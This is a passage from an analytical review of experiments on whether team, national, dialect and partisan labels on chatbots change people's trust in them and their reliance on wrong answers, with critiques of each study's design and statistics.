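If people think of chatbots mainly as machines, they may treat all of them as outsiders. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed 230 people answers to moral dilemmas and everyday choices, each with a written justification. People wrote some of the answers, and two models in the GPT-3.5 family, now several generations old, wrote the others. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They received a small payment for each correct guess.

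Participants correctly guessed whether AI or a person had written an answer 64 percent of the time for one model's set of answers and 71 percent for the other's. In these two sets, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them. The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation for choices with no moral stakes, a third for dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley, and half for dilemmas such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Yet in the footbridge type of dilemma, participants agreed more with the answers AI actually wrote, mainly those from the newer model. They tended to attribute the answers they liked to people.

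Garcia and colleagues suggest ingroup bias as one explanation, with "human" as the ingroup and "AI" as the outgroup. They did not measure whether participants thought in those terms. They also did not assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so participants' reactions to an answer could have shaped those beliefs. For example, someone who finds an answer repellent may conclude that no human would have written it. Randomly assigning participants to be told that an answer came from a person or an AI would remove this problem.

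A study led from the University of Melbourne did assign the label at random, and found no sign of such a bias. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) adapted Tajfel's dot-guessing task for 500 people in the United States, without sorting anyone into groups. Participants judged whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a given value. They then allocated resources to another agent, described as either a human or an AI, which had supposedly made the same judgement or the opposite one.

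The researchers scored favouritism from −12 to 12. A score of 0 meant the participant treated agents the same whether or not they agreed with her, and a positive score meant she favoured those that agreed. The average score towards AI agents was 3.46 when favouritism competed with the largest joint payout and 3.04 when it competed with an equal split. They had predicted more discrimination towards AI than towards humans, but the estimated difference was 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61.

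Participants favoured whichever agent agreed with them, so similarity was enough to produce the result without any group, and it does not show that people saw the AI as one of their own. Because the scores compare agreeing agents with disagreeing ones, they would probably miss a tendency to give every AI a little less. Participants who said they trusted AI more did not show more favouritism towards an AI that agreed with them, which is a reason not to treat generosity towards a chatbot as a measure of trust in it.

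*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that the behaviour of the group mattered more than an AI label. The researchers put 236 people into groups of three humans and one bot, which they introduced as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all four players put in everything, each ended the round with 150 tokens. A player who kept her 100 while the others put in all of theirs ended with 212.5, so each player had a reason to let the others contribute.

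People's contributions depended mainly on how much they and the group had contributed in the previous round. Groups with an AI member showed no significant difference in cooperation, although the researchers had expected less. A test they added after registering their plans indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens.

However, players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done. Mutzner and colleagues note that this may have made its identity matter less. By contrast, someone reading a chatbot's answer knows that it came from the chatbot. The experiment also measured willingness to share money with a group, which people can do without thinking of every player as a fellow member.

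Whether people see AI as an outgroup therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the person. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, which is based partly on word associations in large collections of text, suggests that AI may seem more foreign to some users than to others.

The maple leaf could increase reliance on a chatbot even if people have a strong bias against machines. Suppose people follow a human adviser on 70 of 100 questions and an unlabelled chatbot on 60. If a shared-group label raises the chatbot's figure to 65, the label has increased reliance, even though people still follow the human more often. The claim about Claire compares two chatbots, so experiments that compare chatbots with people can show only that the label may have to offset a bias against machines.

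### Whether trust comes first

Premises 1 and 2 assume that users first see the assistant as a fellow member and then trust it more. *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team* (Oberhofer, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment that suggests trust can come first. It studied 18 teams, each made up of three people and a social robot. Trust in the group appeared to encourage trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, and this made them more likely to see it as part of the ingroup.

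If Oberhofer is right, a survey showing that people trust the chatbots they regard as "one of us" would be weak evidence that seeing a chatbot as a group member causes misplaced trust. Suppose Claire's assistant answers her questions correctly for months, she comes to trust it, and only then begins to think of it as a fellow Canadian. Her sense of shared membership would be a result of the assistant's good record.

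Eighteen teams is a small sample for working out which of several related attitudes came first, and the attitudes could also influence each other. *Trusting Robots in Teams* (2019), an experiment with 54 teams, provides some evidence that identification can lead to trust. The experimenters had some teams assemble their own robots, to make the teams identify with the robots. They also gave some teams, robots included, a team name and matching T-shirts. Assembling the robots increased trust in them, while the shared team identity increased trust in teammates.

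The experimenters created these conditions before measuring trust, so prior trust is unlikely to explain the differences. But the name and T-shirts are much closer to a shared-group label than assembling a robot is, and they reportedly increased trust between teammates. People who have built a robot may trust it because they know how it works or because they partly created it, even if they don't see it as a fellow member. Neither reason would apply to Claire, who has only been shown a maple leaf.

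## Experiments with team, national and dialect labels

Researchers tested a bare team label on computers long before chatbots were common. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by how much they would help someone survive in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments on each item with a computer and ranked the items again.

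The experimenters told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer". They told the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". They also told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count. The computer gave everyone the same information about the items. It generated its ranking from the student's own by a fixed rule, so the two rankings differed by the same amount for every student. If a student ranked an item second, for example, the computer ranked it fifth.

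Students who expected to share an evaluation with the computer moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's (F = 10.80), but the team name had no detectable effect (F = 0.23). An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation among people. It averages about 1 when a treatment has no effect, and must exceed about 4 to be significant in an experiment of this size. The shared evaluation also made students more likely to think of the computer as a teammate and as similar to themselves, while the team name did neither. The label therefore seems to have failed at premise 1, before it could affect trust or reliance.

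Nass and colleagues were too confident when they argued that the sample was large enough because the F values for the team name were all below 1. Bond and Smith found that an outgroup majority reduced conformity by about a fifth of a standard deviation in American experiments. If the team name had an effect of that size, more than a quarter of experiments with 56 people would still produce an F of 0.23 or less.

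They also suggested that a team name might work only when it leads people to feel that they share a fate with their teammate. The name had little chance to do this in their experiment, because they told every student outright whether the evaluation would be shared. Claire's assistant doesn't say whether its fate is tied to hers, so the maple leaf could lead her to feel that it is.

In *Persuasive computing*, Xu and Lombard (2017) found nearly the reverse. They had 72 students discuss dilemmas with three computer programs. Each student picked a colour, and the programs then took either that colour or three different ones. Matching colours raised the students' identification with the programs from 3.99 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, while a shared evaluation made no significant difference. Students who identified more strongly also shifted their opinions further towards the programs' view.

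This gives some support to premises 1 and 3. However, the experimenters assigned colours, not identification, so the link between identification and opinion change is only a correlation. They did not predict a direct effect of colour on opinions. Matching colours also made the three programs look like a united group, which could add to the pressure on anyone who disagreed with them.

A later experiment, reported in *When expert recommendation contradicts peer opinion* (Wang, Molina and Sundar, 2020), compared human and AI advisers. Participants saw a website on which an expert and a crowd of users disagreed about a photo for a business profile. The expert was either a human or an AI, and came from the participant's national ingroup, an outgroup or, as a neutral control, an unstated country. When the expert disliked the photo, a human expert from the ingroup influenced participants' judgements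 more than one of unstated origin.

National origin did not seem to matter for AI experts, according to Penn State's article on the research, *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers*. Yet the AI experts were as influential overall as the human ones. People may take advice from a machine without thinking of it as having a nationality, in which case premise 1 fails while reliance stays high.

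However, the experiment divided 353 people among 12 combinations of expert, origin and rating, or about 29 in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the AI's origin. Finding a significant effect for humans and a nonsignificant one for AI also does not show that the two effects differ, which requires a direct test of the difference.

### National labels on chatbots

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran a larger test in which people talked to a chatbot. They introduced it to 403 American adults either as DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, or as ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants debated whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or whether social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot always argued against their view.

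The chatbot was persuasive under both names. Participants' average agreement with its side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the national label did not significantly affect the shift. A Bayes factor analysis found the data about 12 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. A further test ruled out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more. The analysis excluded participants who could not recall the chatbot's name and country, so forgetting the label cannot explain the results.

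Before the conversation, participants did rate the "American" chatbot higher on human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity (d = 0.26 standard deviations), but their ratings of its competence did not differ. Claire's question about percentages depends on competence, so this effect would give her little reason to accept the answer. It might matter more for questions on which an assistant could take sides.

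Liu and colleagues' results therefore partly support premise 2 and do not support premise 3. They did not test an unlabelled chatbot, so their comparison cannot show whether Americans trusted the American chatbot more than usual or the Chinese one less. The chatbot's introduction also gave only the developer's nationality, so a participant could accept that an American company had made the chatbot without regarding it as a fellow American.

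National feeling seems to have had little to do with how people responded to the label. The researchers measured collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive attachment to one's own group. Participants who scored higher on it shifted their opinions less, but they resisted the American chatbot as much as the Chinese one. If they had seen the chatbots as representatives of the United States and China, they should have resisted the Chinese one more.

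A national label can also indicate who regulates an assistant and who is answerable for its mistakes. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had used both domestic and foreign AI products. The more confidence respondents had in the country's institutions, the greater their emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT.

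Claire could likewise trust a Canadian assistant because she trusts Canadian privacy law, without thinking of the assistant as one of her own. But the survey cannot separate that explanation from group membership, because people who trust their country's institutions may also identify more strongly with the country. DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in many ways besides nationality, and restrictions in China make ChatGPT harder to use. The survey bears only on premise 2, since it measured people's stated trust and did not record whether they followed advice.

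### Money sent to an AI partner

The clearest evidence of favouritism towards an ingroup AI comes from experiments with money. *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 160 participants each, the first in a laboratory in China and the second online in the United States. Participants played a trust game with an AI that belonged to either their ingroup or an outgroup and was either humanlike or not. They trusted the ingroup AI significantly more than the outgroup AI, and the humanlike AI more than the non-humanlike one.

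Trust games generally work like the one that Telga and colleagues used. If Claire sends $6 to an AI partner, the partner might receive $18 and decide how much to return. She comes out ahead if it returns more than $6, so her decision depends mainly on whether she expects it to share. To accept its answer about percentages, she would have to expect it to be correct. A partner could be generous without being good at arithmetic, or the reverse.

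People may also send money because they like a partner or want their own side to do well. In the American experiment, Sun and colleagues found that an emotional connection with the AI partly explained people's trust in it. Such a connection might also make Claire more willing to believe the AI's answers, but researchers can't tell from the amount she sends whether it does.

The experiments also had no neutral control, so some or all of the gap could be distrust of the outgroup AI. For example, participants might have sent $5 to an unlabelled AI, $5 to the ingroup AI and $4 to the outgroup AI, in which case the ingroup label would have added nothing. With that reservation, the results support the part of premise 2 that concerns a rise in trust. They do not show that anyone trusted the ingroup AI more than its performance deserved.

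*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in January 2026, that would address part of this problem. Participants act as employers who choose between types of worker. The researchers hold the workers' productivity fixed and vary their relative prices, so they can calculate how much efficiency an employer gives up to favour an ingroup AI. However, the experiment would measure whom participants hire, which is different from whether they believe what an AI tells them.

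### Shared language and dialect

A chatbot can also suggest common ground through the way it writes. In a bachelor's thesis, *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) had 108 people discuss moral dilemmas with one of three chatbots. One was warm, one wrote as if it and the user were working through the problem together, and one was neutral. Oleksa measured weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the chatbot's recommendation divided by how far their first answer was from it. Someone who starts at 20 on a scale, receives a recommendation of 60 and ends at 30 has a weight of advice of 0.25.

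The three chatbots did not differ significantly on this measure. But participants also saw no meaningful difference in the chatbots' warmth or togetherness, so the experiment hardly tested whether a sense of shared purpose affects reliance. In an exploratory analysis, participants who were unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. That would be an effect of warmth, which a chatbot can show without belonging to the user's group.

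Dialect is a stronger cue because, among people, it usually indicates group membership. In *Talking like one of us* (Sievers and Russwinkel, 2024), 17 people in northern Germany talked to a robot in both High German, the standard language, and Low German, a regional one. They rated the robot as warmer when it spoke Low German (p = 0.027), but not significantly more competent (p = 0.378). Ten of the 17 knew little or no Low German, so for many it may have been their grandparents' language rather than their own. The experiment did not measure reliance, and warmth alone is not enough to support premise 2.

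An accent can also suggest an identity for an agent without making it seem like a peer. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) describes groups who worked with an agent called Phoenix. Participants generally imagined Phoenix's race to match its accent, but one group treated the British-accented version as a technological helper throughout. This is only one group, but it illustrates how premise 1 could fail even when someone recognizes the identity a voice suggests.

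The largest dialect experiment measured people's behavior as well as their feelings. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang. Each participant worked with two agents, one that wrote in their own dialect and a control that wrote in standard American English.

Participants watched short videos designed to test their attention, then answered difficult questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, an agent offered to help, and the participant chose either "Use LLM's response" or "I'll figure it out myself". The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which participants chose the agent's response. They told participants they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones.

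The agents used lines written in advance rather than live chatbot replies. The researchers had GPT-4 translate a set of friendly, moderately confident phrases into each dialect, using examples of African American English and imitations of celebrities such as RuPaul for the Queer slang. They kept a phrase only if at least four of five reviewers recognized the dialect. They analyzed only data from the 399 African American English speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who thought the agent was using the intended dialect, so the results are not due to people missing the cue.

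The table gives the effects Basoah and colleagues found, in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the standard-English agent and negative numbers favour the one that used the participant's dialect.

| Outcome | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
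| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Stated preference | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Contrary to premises 2 and 3, the African American English speakers had less trust in the agent that used their dialect and relied on it slightly less. The effect on reliance is small, and most of the other experiments had far too few participants to detect an effect that small. Even the test by Liu and colleagues, which ruled out effects of 0.28 or more, could have missed an effect of 0.12.

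The Queer slang speakers felt more social presence, a sense of connection with the agent, when it used their slang, but they did not trust it more or rely on it more. The paper's summary says both groups relied more on the standard-English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for the Queer slang speakers (p = 0.09).

Queer slang speakers who felt more social presence from the slang-using agent also tended to rely on it more (r = 0.26). Yet slang raised social presence without raising reliance. People who are inclined to rely on an agent may also tend to feel connected to it, or slang may have encouraged reliance but also caused frustration that cancelled the gain. Either way, a correlation between closeness and reliance in a survey would be poor evidence that making a chatbot seem closer leads people to follow it.

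### Membership or imitation

Participants' comments suggest that some took the dialect as a sign of group membership and others as an imitation. One African American English speaker wrote that the agent's answers "felt more like me talking". Another objected to an AI using such language, especially if the person programming it was not Black. Among the Queer slang speakers, one enjoyed "being called diva", while another thought the agent was mocking LGBT people.

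In Seaborn's terms, the first person in each pair describes something like identity passing and the second describes identity rejection. But even the welcoming comments are weak evidence that users saw the agent as a member of their group. Someone may enjoy being called diva as a joke, and a user may like an agent because it sounds like her personally rather than like her group.

The researchers suggest that African American English speakers were less receptive because many learn the dialect as children from their families and community, whereas people usually pick up Queer slang later. An agent that uses a dialect people learned in childhood may seem to claim a background it cannot have. This explanation fits the objections, but the experiment did not test it, and the two dialects differ in many other ways.

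Participants' comments also included reasons that had little to do with whether the agent belonged to the group. The researchers tagged about 16 percent of the African American English speakers' comments as describing the standard-English agent as easy to understand, and about 12 percent as describing it as formal. Some participants associated the dialect with improper English, and others expected an AI to write in standard English. One Queer slang speaker said that even people who use the slang do not use it constantly.

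A dialect therefore changes the text itself, including how clear and professional it seems, as well as the group an agent appears to belong to. It also brings in any prejudice about the dialect, which its own speakers may share. The maple leaf is a cleaner test in this respect, because Claire and Daniel read the same words. Standard English isn't entirely neutral either, since many people associate it with authority and competence.

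*Finding A Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots that used African American English, found that the results depended on whether the chatbot communicated by text or voice. Basoah and colleagues tested only written phrases, so users might respond differently to a convincing voice.

### Right and wrong advice

Apart from those with party labels, none of these experiments separated following right advice from following wrong advice, so none tests premise 4. Most could not have done so, because an opinion about social media or a choice between two dilemmas cannot be marked right or wrong. The desert problem is more factual, but the computer's ranking depended on each student's first attempt, so a student who moved towards it could have made a good ranking worse or a bad one better.

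The questions about the videos had correct answers, but the researchers withheld them. Participants saw how an agent offered its help and then decided whether to use an answer they could not inspect. They had no way to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so the dialect could change only how often they accepted answers overall.

Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and a user must decide whether to accept each one without seeing it. If she accepts 10 when the agent writes in standard English and 8 when it writes in her dialect, then on average the dialect leads her to accept one fewer wrong answer and one fewer right one. Claire can read her assistant's answer before she decides, so in her case a label could also affect whether she catches the mistake.

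## Experiments with politically aligned chatbots

A party label is more likely to work than a team colour or a maple leaf, because party supporters already have an opposing side in mind and the group seems relevant to the answer on political questions. Political fact-checks can also be right or wrong, so experiments that use them can come close to testing premise 4.

### Right and wrong fact-checks

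For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones, and each was told to reflect its side's principles. The researchers did not tell participants that the bots were liberal or conservative, but they did name some of the sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most participants recognized which way each bot leaned.

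In two studies, 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated it again. The bot began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. In the first study, 412 people used each of two bots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one of the bots for all eight.

These ratings measure trust in a headline, not in the bot. The change in a rating after a verdict is closer to what Lee and See call reliance, because it measures how much the advice altered the person's judgement. The table gives the average changes.

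| Headline and verdict | Assigned bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as right verdicts raised it. Participants were harder to mislead about false headlines, where wrong verdicts had a little over half the effect of right ones in the first study and about a third in the second. Participants may have spotted some of the wrong verdicts. But the bots' mistakes were not random, so the headlines they misjudged may have been ones on which people were harder to persuade.

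Shared politics made very little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's political leaning, with a Cliff's delta of 0.11. If every result from one condition is paired with every result from the other, and there are no ties, this means the same-side bot produced the larger rise in about 55 or 56 of every 100 pairs. The delta was 0.09 when He and colleagues used participants' own judgments of the bot's politics. For false headlines, they found no effect of perceived political distance.

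These comparisons mostly reflect correct verdicts, because the left-leaning bot labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning bot 80 to 86 percent. Testing whether shared politics makes mistakes more persuasive requires a statistical model with a term that lets the effect of shared politics differ between correct and incorrect verdicts. The main model has no such term. It predicts the change in trust from the verdict, the participant's political distance from the bot, their distance from the headline, and the interaction of the two distances. The paper's additional models cover other matters, such as the order of the bots and whether participants chose them.

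Without that term, the average could hide a large effect for wrong verdicts. Suppose a bot labels 90 of 100 true headlines correctly and calls the other 10 false. Shared politics adds 0.1 to the rise in trust in a headline after each right verdict, and 0.5 to the fall after each wrong one. The average effect is only 0.04 (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5), even though shared politics makes the mistakes much more persuasive. He and colleagues' averages for wrong verdicts also combine the two bots. They are good evidence that people follow a fact-checker's mistakes, but they don't show whether people follow those mistakes more when the bot shares their politics.

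### Choosing a like-minded assistant

Politics had a much clearer effect on which bot people picked. In the second study, 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The higher rate among liberals seems partly due to the left-leaning bot's general appeal, since 75.4 percent of moderates also chose it. Compared with moderates, liberals chose their own side's bot 13 percentage points more often and conservatives chose theirs 40 points more often.

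Group identity may therefore have more influence on which assistant people use than on how far they believe it. This matters because over-reliance depends on both:

wrong answers accepted = questions asked × assistant's error rate × share of its errors the user accepts

The claim about Claire concerns the last of these factors. But if she picks an assistant because it is Canadian, the label can also change the error rate. If she accepts half of any assistant's wrong answers, then over 100 questions she would accept 5 from an assistant that errs 10 percent of the time and 10 from a Canadian one that errs 20 percent of the time. Choosing by the label would double her mistakes even though she is no more credulous. An experiment that assigns people an assistant rather than letting them choose one cannot detect this effect.

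People sometimes give up accuracy for shared politics. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Marks and colleagues in which people sorted shapes into categories, a task unrelated to politics. They sought advice from sources who shared their political views, even when those sources were less competent.

Users of the social network X also differ by party in which chatbot they ask to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok, which its developer set up to give less "woke" answers, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6 percent of the time. Yet in a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with human fact-checkers about equally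 often (54.5 percent for Grok and 57.7 percent for Perplexity). In this case, choosing a bot by party probably affected which mistakes users saw more than it affected how many they saw.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions. But people can prefer a like-minded assistant without thinking of it as a member of their group, since they may enjoy agreement whoever it comes from.

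People do not always choose the chatbot that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers tailored to each person's answers on a questionnaire about values. Participants read the advisers' responses to everyday dilemmas and chose which one they would rather ask. They most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, which received 40 percent of choices. This fits Turner's idea that disagreement is most informative when it comes from someone similar. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched them on both values and decisions.

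### Bonus and penalty

People may rely more on their own side's chatbot than on the other side's because they rely on their own side's more than on a neutral one (an ingroup bonus), because they rely on the other side's less than on a neutral one (an outgroup penalty), or both. The total gap is the sum of the bonus and the penalty.

The claim about Claire requires an in-group bonus. If there were only an out-group penalty, she would follow her Canadian assistant as often as Daniel follows his unlabelled one. The main harm of labels would then be that people reject good answers from assistants they see as foreign.

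In the best measurement so far, a chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT for three rounds. Every participant held at least one belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

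Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of this group, the warning also linked Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, to that party and showed him with one of its politicians.

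Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger partisan warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent with the stronger one. A general warning that chatbots can be biased had no detectable effect, so a reminder of bias does not explain the partisan warnings' effect.

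Because the chatbot was arguing for the expert consensus, its loss of persuasiveness resembles under-reliance. The same warning might have protected people from a chatbot that argued against that consensus, but the experiment did not include one. It also had no condition in which ChatGPT appeared to favour the participant's own party, so it could not show whether that would make the chatbot more persuasive.

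### Strong and weak partisans

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in resistance to ChatGPT between strong and weak partisans, or between people who were more and less hostile to the other party. If people resisted ChatGPT because they saw it as part of the outgroup, strong partisans should have resisted it more. Participants may instead have taken the warning as information that the source was slanted, which they could use without caring much about either party.

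However, the test was too imprecise to rule out an effect of identity. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.06. If strong and weak partisans each made up half of the sample, the standard error for the difference between them would be roughly twice as large, or about 0.11. Even if the warning reduced persuasion three times as much among strong partisans as among weak ones (0.33 against 0.11), the experiment would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

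The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's belief matched their own party's position, which is harder to explain as a sensible correction for slant. For instance, some Republicans who supported rent control read that ChatGPT leaned left, and it then argued against rent control, a policy more popular on the left. Someone who was only correcting for a left-wing slant should have found that argument especially convincing. These participants may instead have come to distrust ChatGPT in general, either because it seemed to belong to the other side or because a biased source seemed careless.

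People who saw the stronger warning also kept engaging with the chatbot's messages, writing more and arguing back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that participants were defending their party, but people may also argue with a source they merely think is slanted.

### Political bias without a label

Politically biased chatbots can sway people from the opposing party who haven't been told about the bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model.

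Democrats who used the conservative model moved an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and 5.5 percent towards veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model moved 5.0 percent towards education and 6.6 percent away from public safety. The models had no party label, so these shifts come from what the models wrote, not from shared party membership.

In the other task, participants discussed unfamiliar policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The conservative model made Democrats more favourable to conservative policies than the neutral model did, but it had no significant effect on Republicans. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans already agreed with these policies, so their support could not rise much further. An experiment like this could miss an ingroup bonus, because people who already accept a claim cannot show much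 extra trust in a chatbot that repeats it.

About 54 percent of the people who used a biased model recognized that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias reduced its influence. This may not conflict with the 28 percent cut in the ChatGPT experiment, because they compared only about 100 people who noticed the bias with about 85 who did not, too few to rule out a cut of that size. Some of those who noticed had a model that favoured their own party, which would give them less reason to resist. It may also be easier to resist a slanted argument after a warning than to undo its influence after noticing the slant halfway through.

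### Chatbots from the user's own party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans describe their view on a political issue and discuss it with a chatbot. They told participants that the chatbot represented either their own party or the other one, and the chatbot either agreed or disagreed with them.

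The same-party chatbot that disagreed with participants is the most relevant to Claire, because an assistant can only talk her out of a right answer by contradicting it. Turner's theory predicts that disagreement from a fellow group member will make people doubt their own view and perhaps change it. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that this chatbot made participants' positions more or less extreme than the other conditions did. But compared with people whose own party's chatbot had agreed with them, these participants placed their party 5.4 points further from themselves on a 100-point scale and felt slightly colder towards it. This is compatible with Turner's theory, since a person can also resolve a disagreement by deciding that those who disagree with her are less like her than she thought.

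Some participants did not notice the disagreement. When the disagreeing chatbot represented their own party, only 54 percent reported that it mostly disagreed with them, compared with 63 percent when it represented the other party. Participants may have expected their own side to agree with them and read the replies that way, or the chatbot may have disagreed more gently when it represented their party.

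The party label also affected how much people trusted AI after the conversation. A chatbot representing the participant's own party raised trust by 0.45 points when it agreed with them and lowered trust by 0.24 points when it disagreed. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they asked about trust in AI in general. Still, a label that raises trust only when the assistant agrees would do little to make Claire accept an answer she would otherwise have rejected. It might instead make her more confident in a mistake she had already made.

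*When AI is (not) in your camp* more strongly supports the part of premise 2 about a rise in trust. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Both conservatives and liberals placed more trust in chatbots that shared their politics, apparently because they saw those chatbots as similar to themselves. When the researchers manipulated similarity directly, greater similarity raised both trust and people's intention to use the chatbot. However, the difference in trust between liberal and conservative chatbots could again reflect extra trust in chatbots that share a person's politics, reduced trust in those that don't, or both.

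There are some signs that political distance lowers trust more than closeness raises it. He and colleagues looked at true headlines that favoured the side a participant opposed. When a bot correctly confirmed them, trust rose less if the participant saw the bot as politically distant than if they saw it as moderately distant (Cliff's delta = 0.27). Bots that participants saw as close to them did not raise trust significantly more than the moderately distant ones. But participants judged the distance themselves, so people who disliked a verdict may have rated the bot as more distant. Participants also had a reason to be wary that was unrelated to identity, since a left-leaning source might be too quick to confirm news that helps the left.

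Some users may not trust a chatbot more for sharing their politics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article from Stanford, reports that prompting models to take a more neutral stance led more users to trust them. However, this finding concerns what a model writes, not which group it appears to belong to.

Renault and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a label alone. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, responses to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, but responses to Perplexity's did not. Republicans may have believed Grok more because of its name, or Democrats may have believed it less. Only the first would be added trust in a politically aligned chatbot, and it would lead to over-reliance only if Republicans also accepted more of Grok's incorrect fact-checks.

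## Other reasons people follow wrong answers

People accept many wrong answers from chatbots that have no group label. If Claire believes a mistake from an assistant labeled Canadian, she might have believed it without the label too, perhaps because the assistant argued well or had agreed with her earlier.

### Over-reliance on unlabelled advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and introduced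 it to participants only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The third experiment, with 420 students, comes closest to Claire's situation. For the first four questions, the adviser argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. For the fifth, the researchers picked the question the student had been most confidently right about, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, while others got no feedback. Some had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many chose the wrong answer to the fifth question.

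| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

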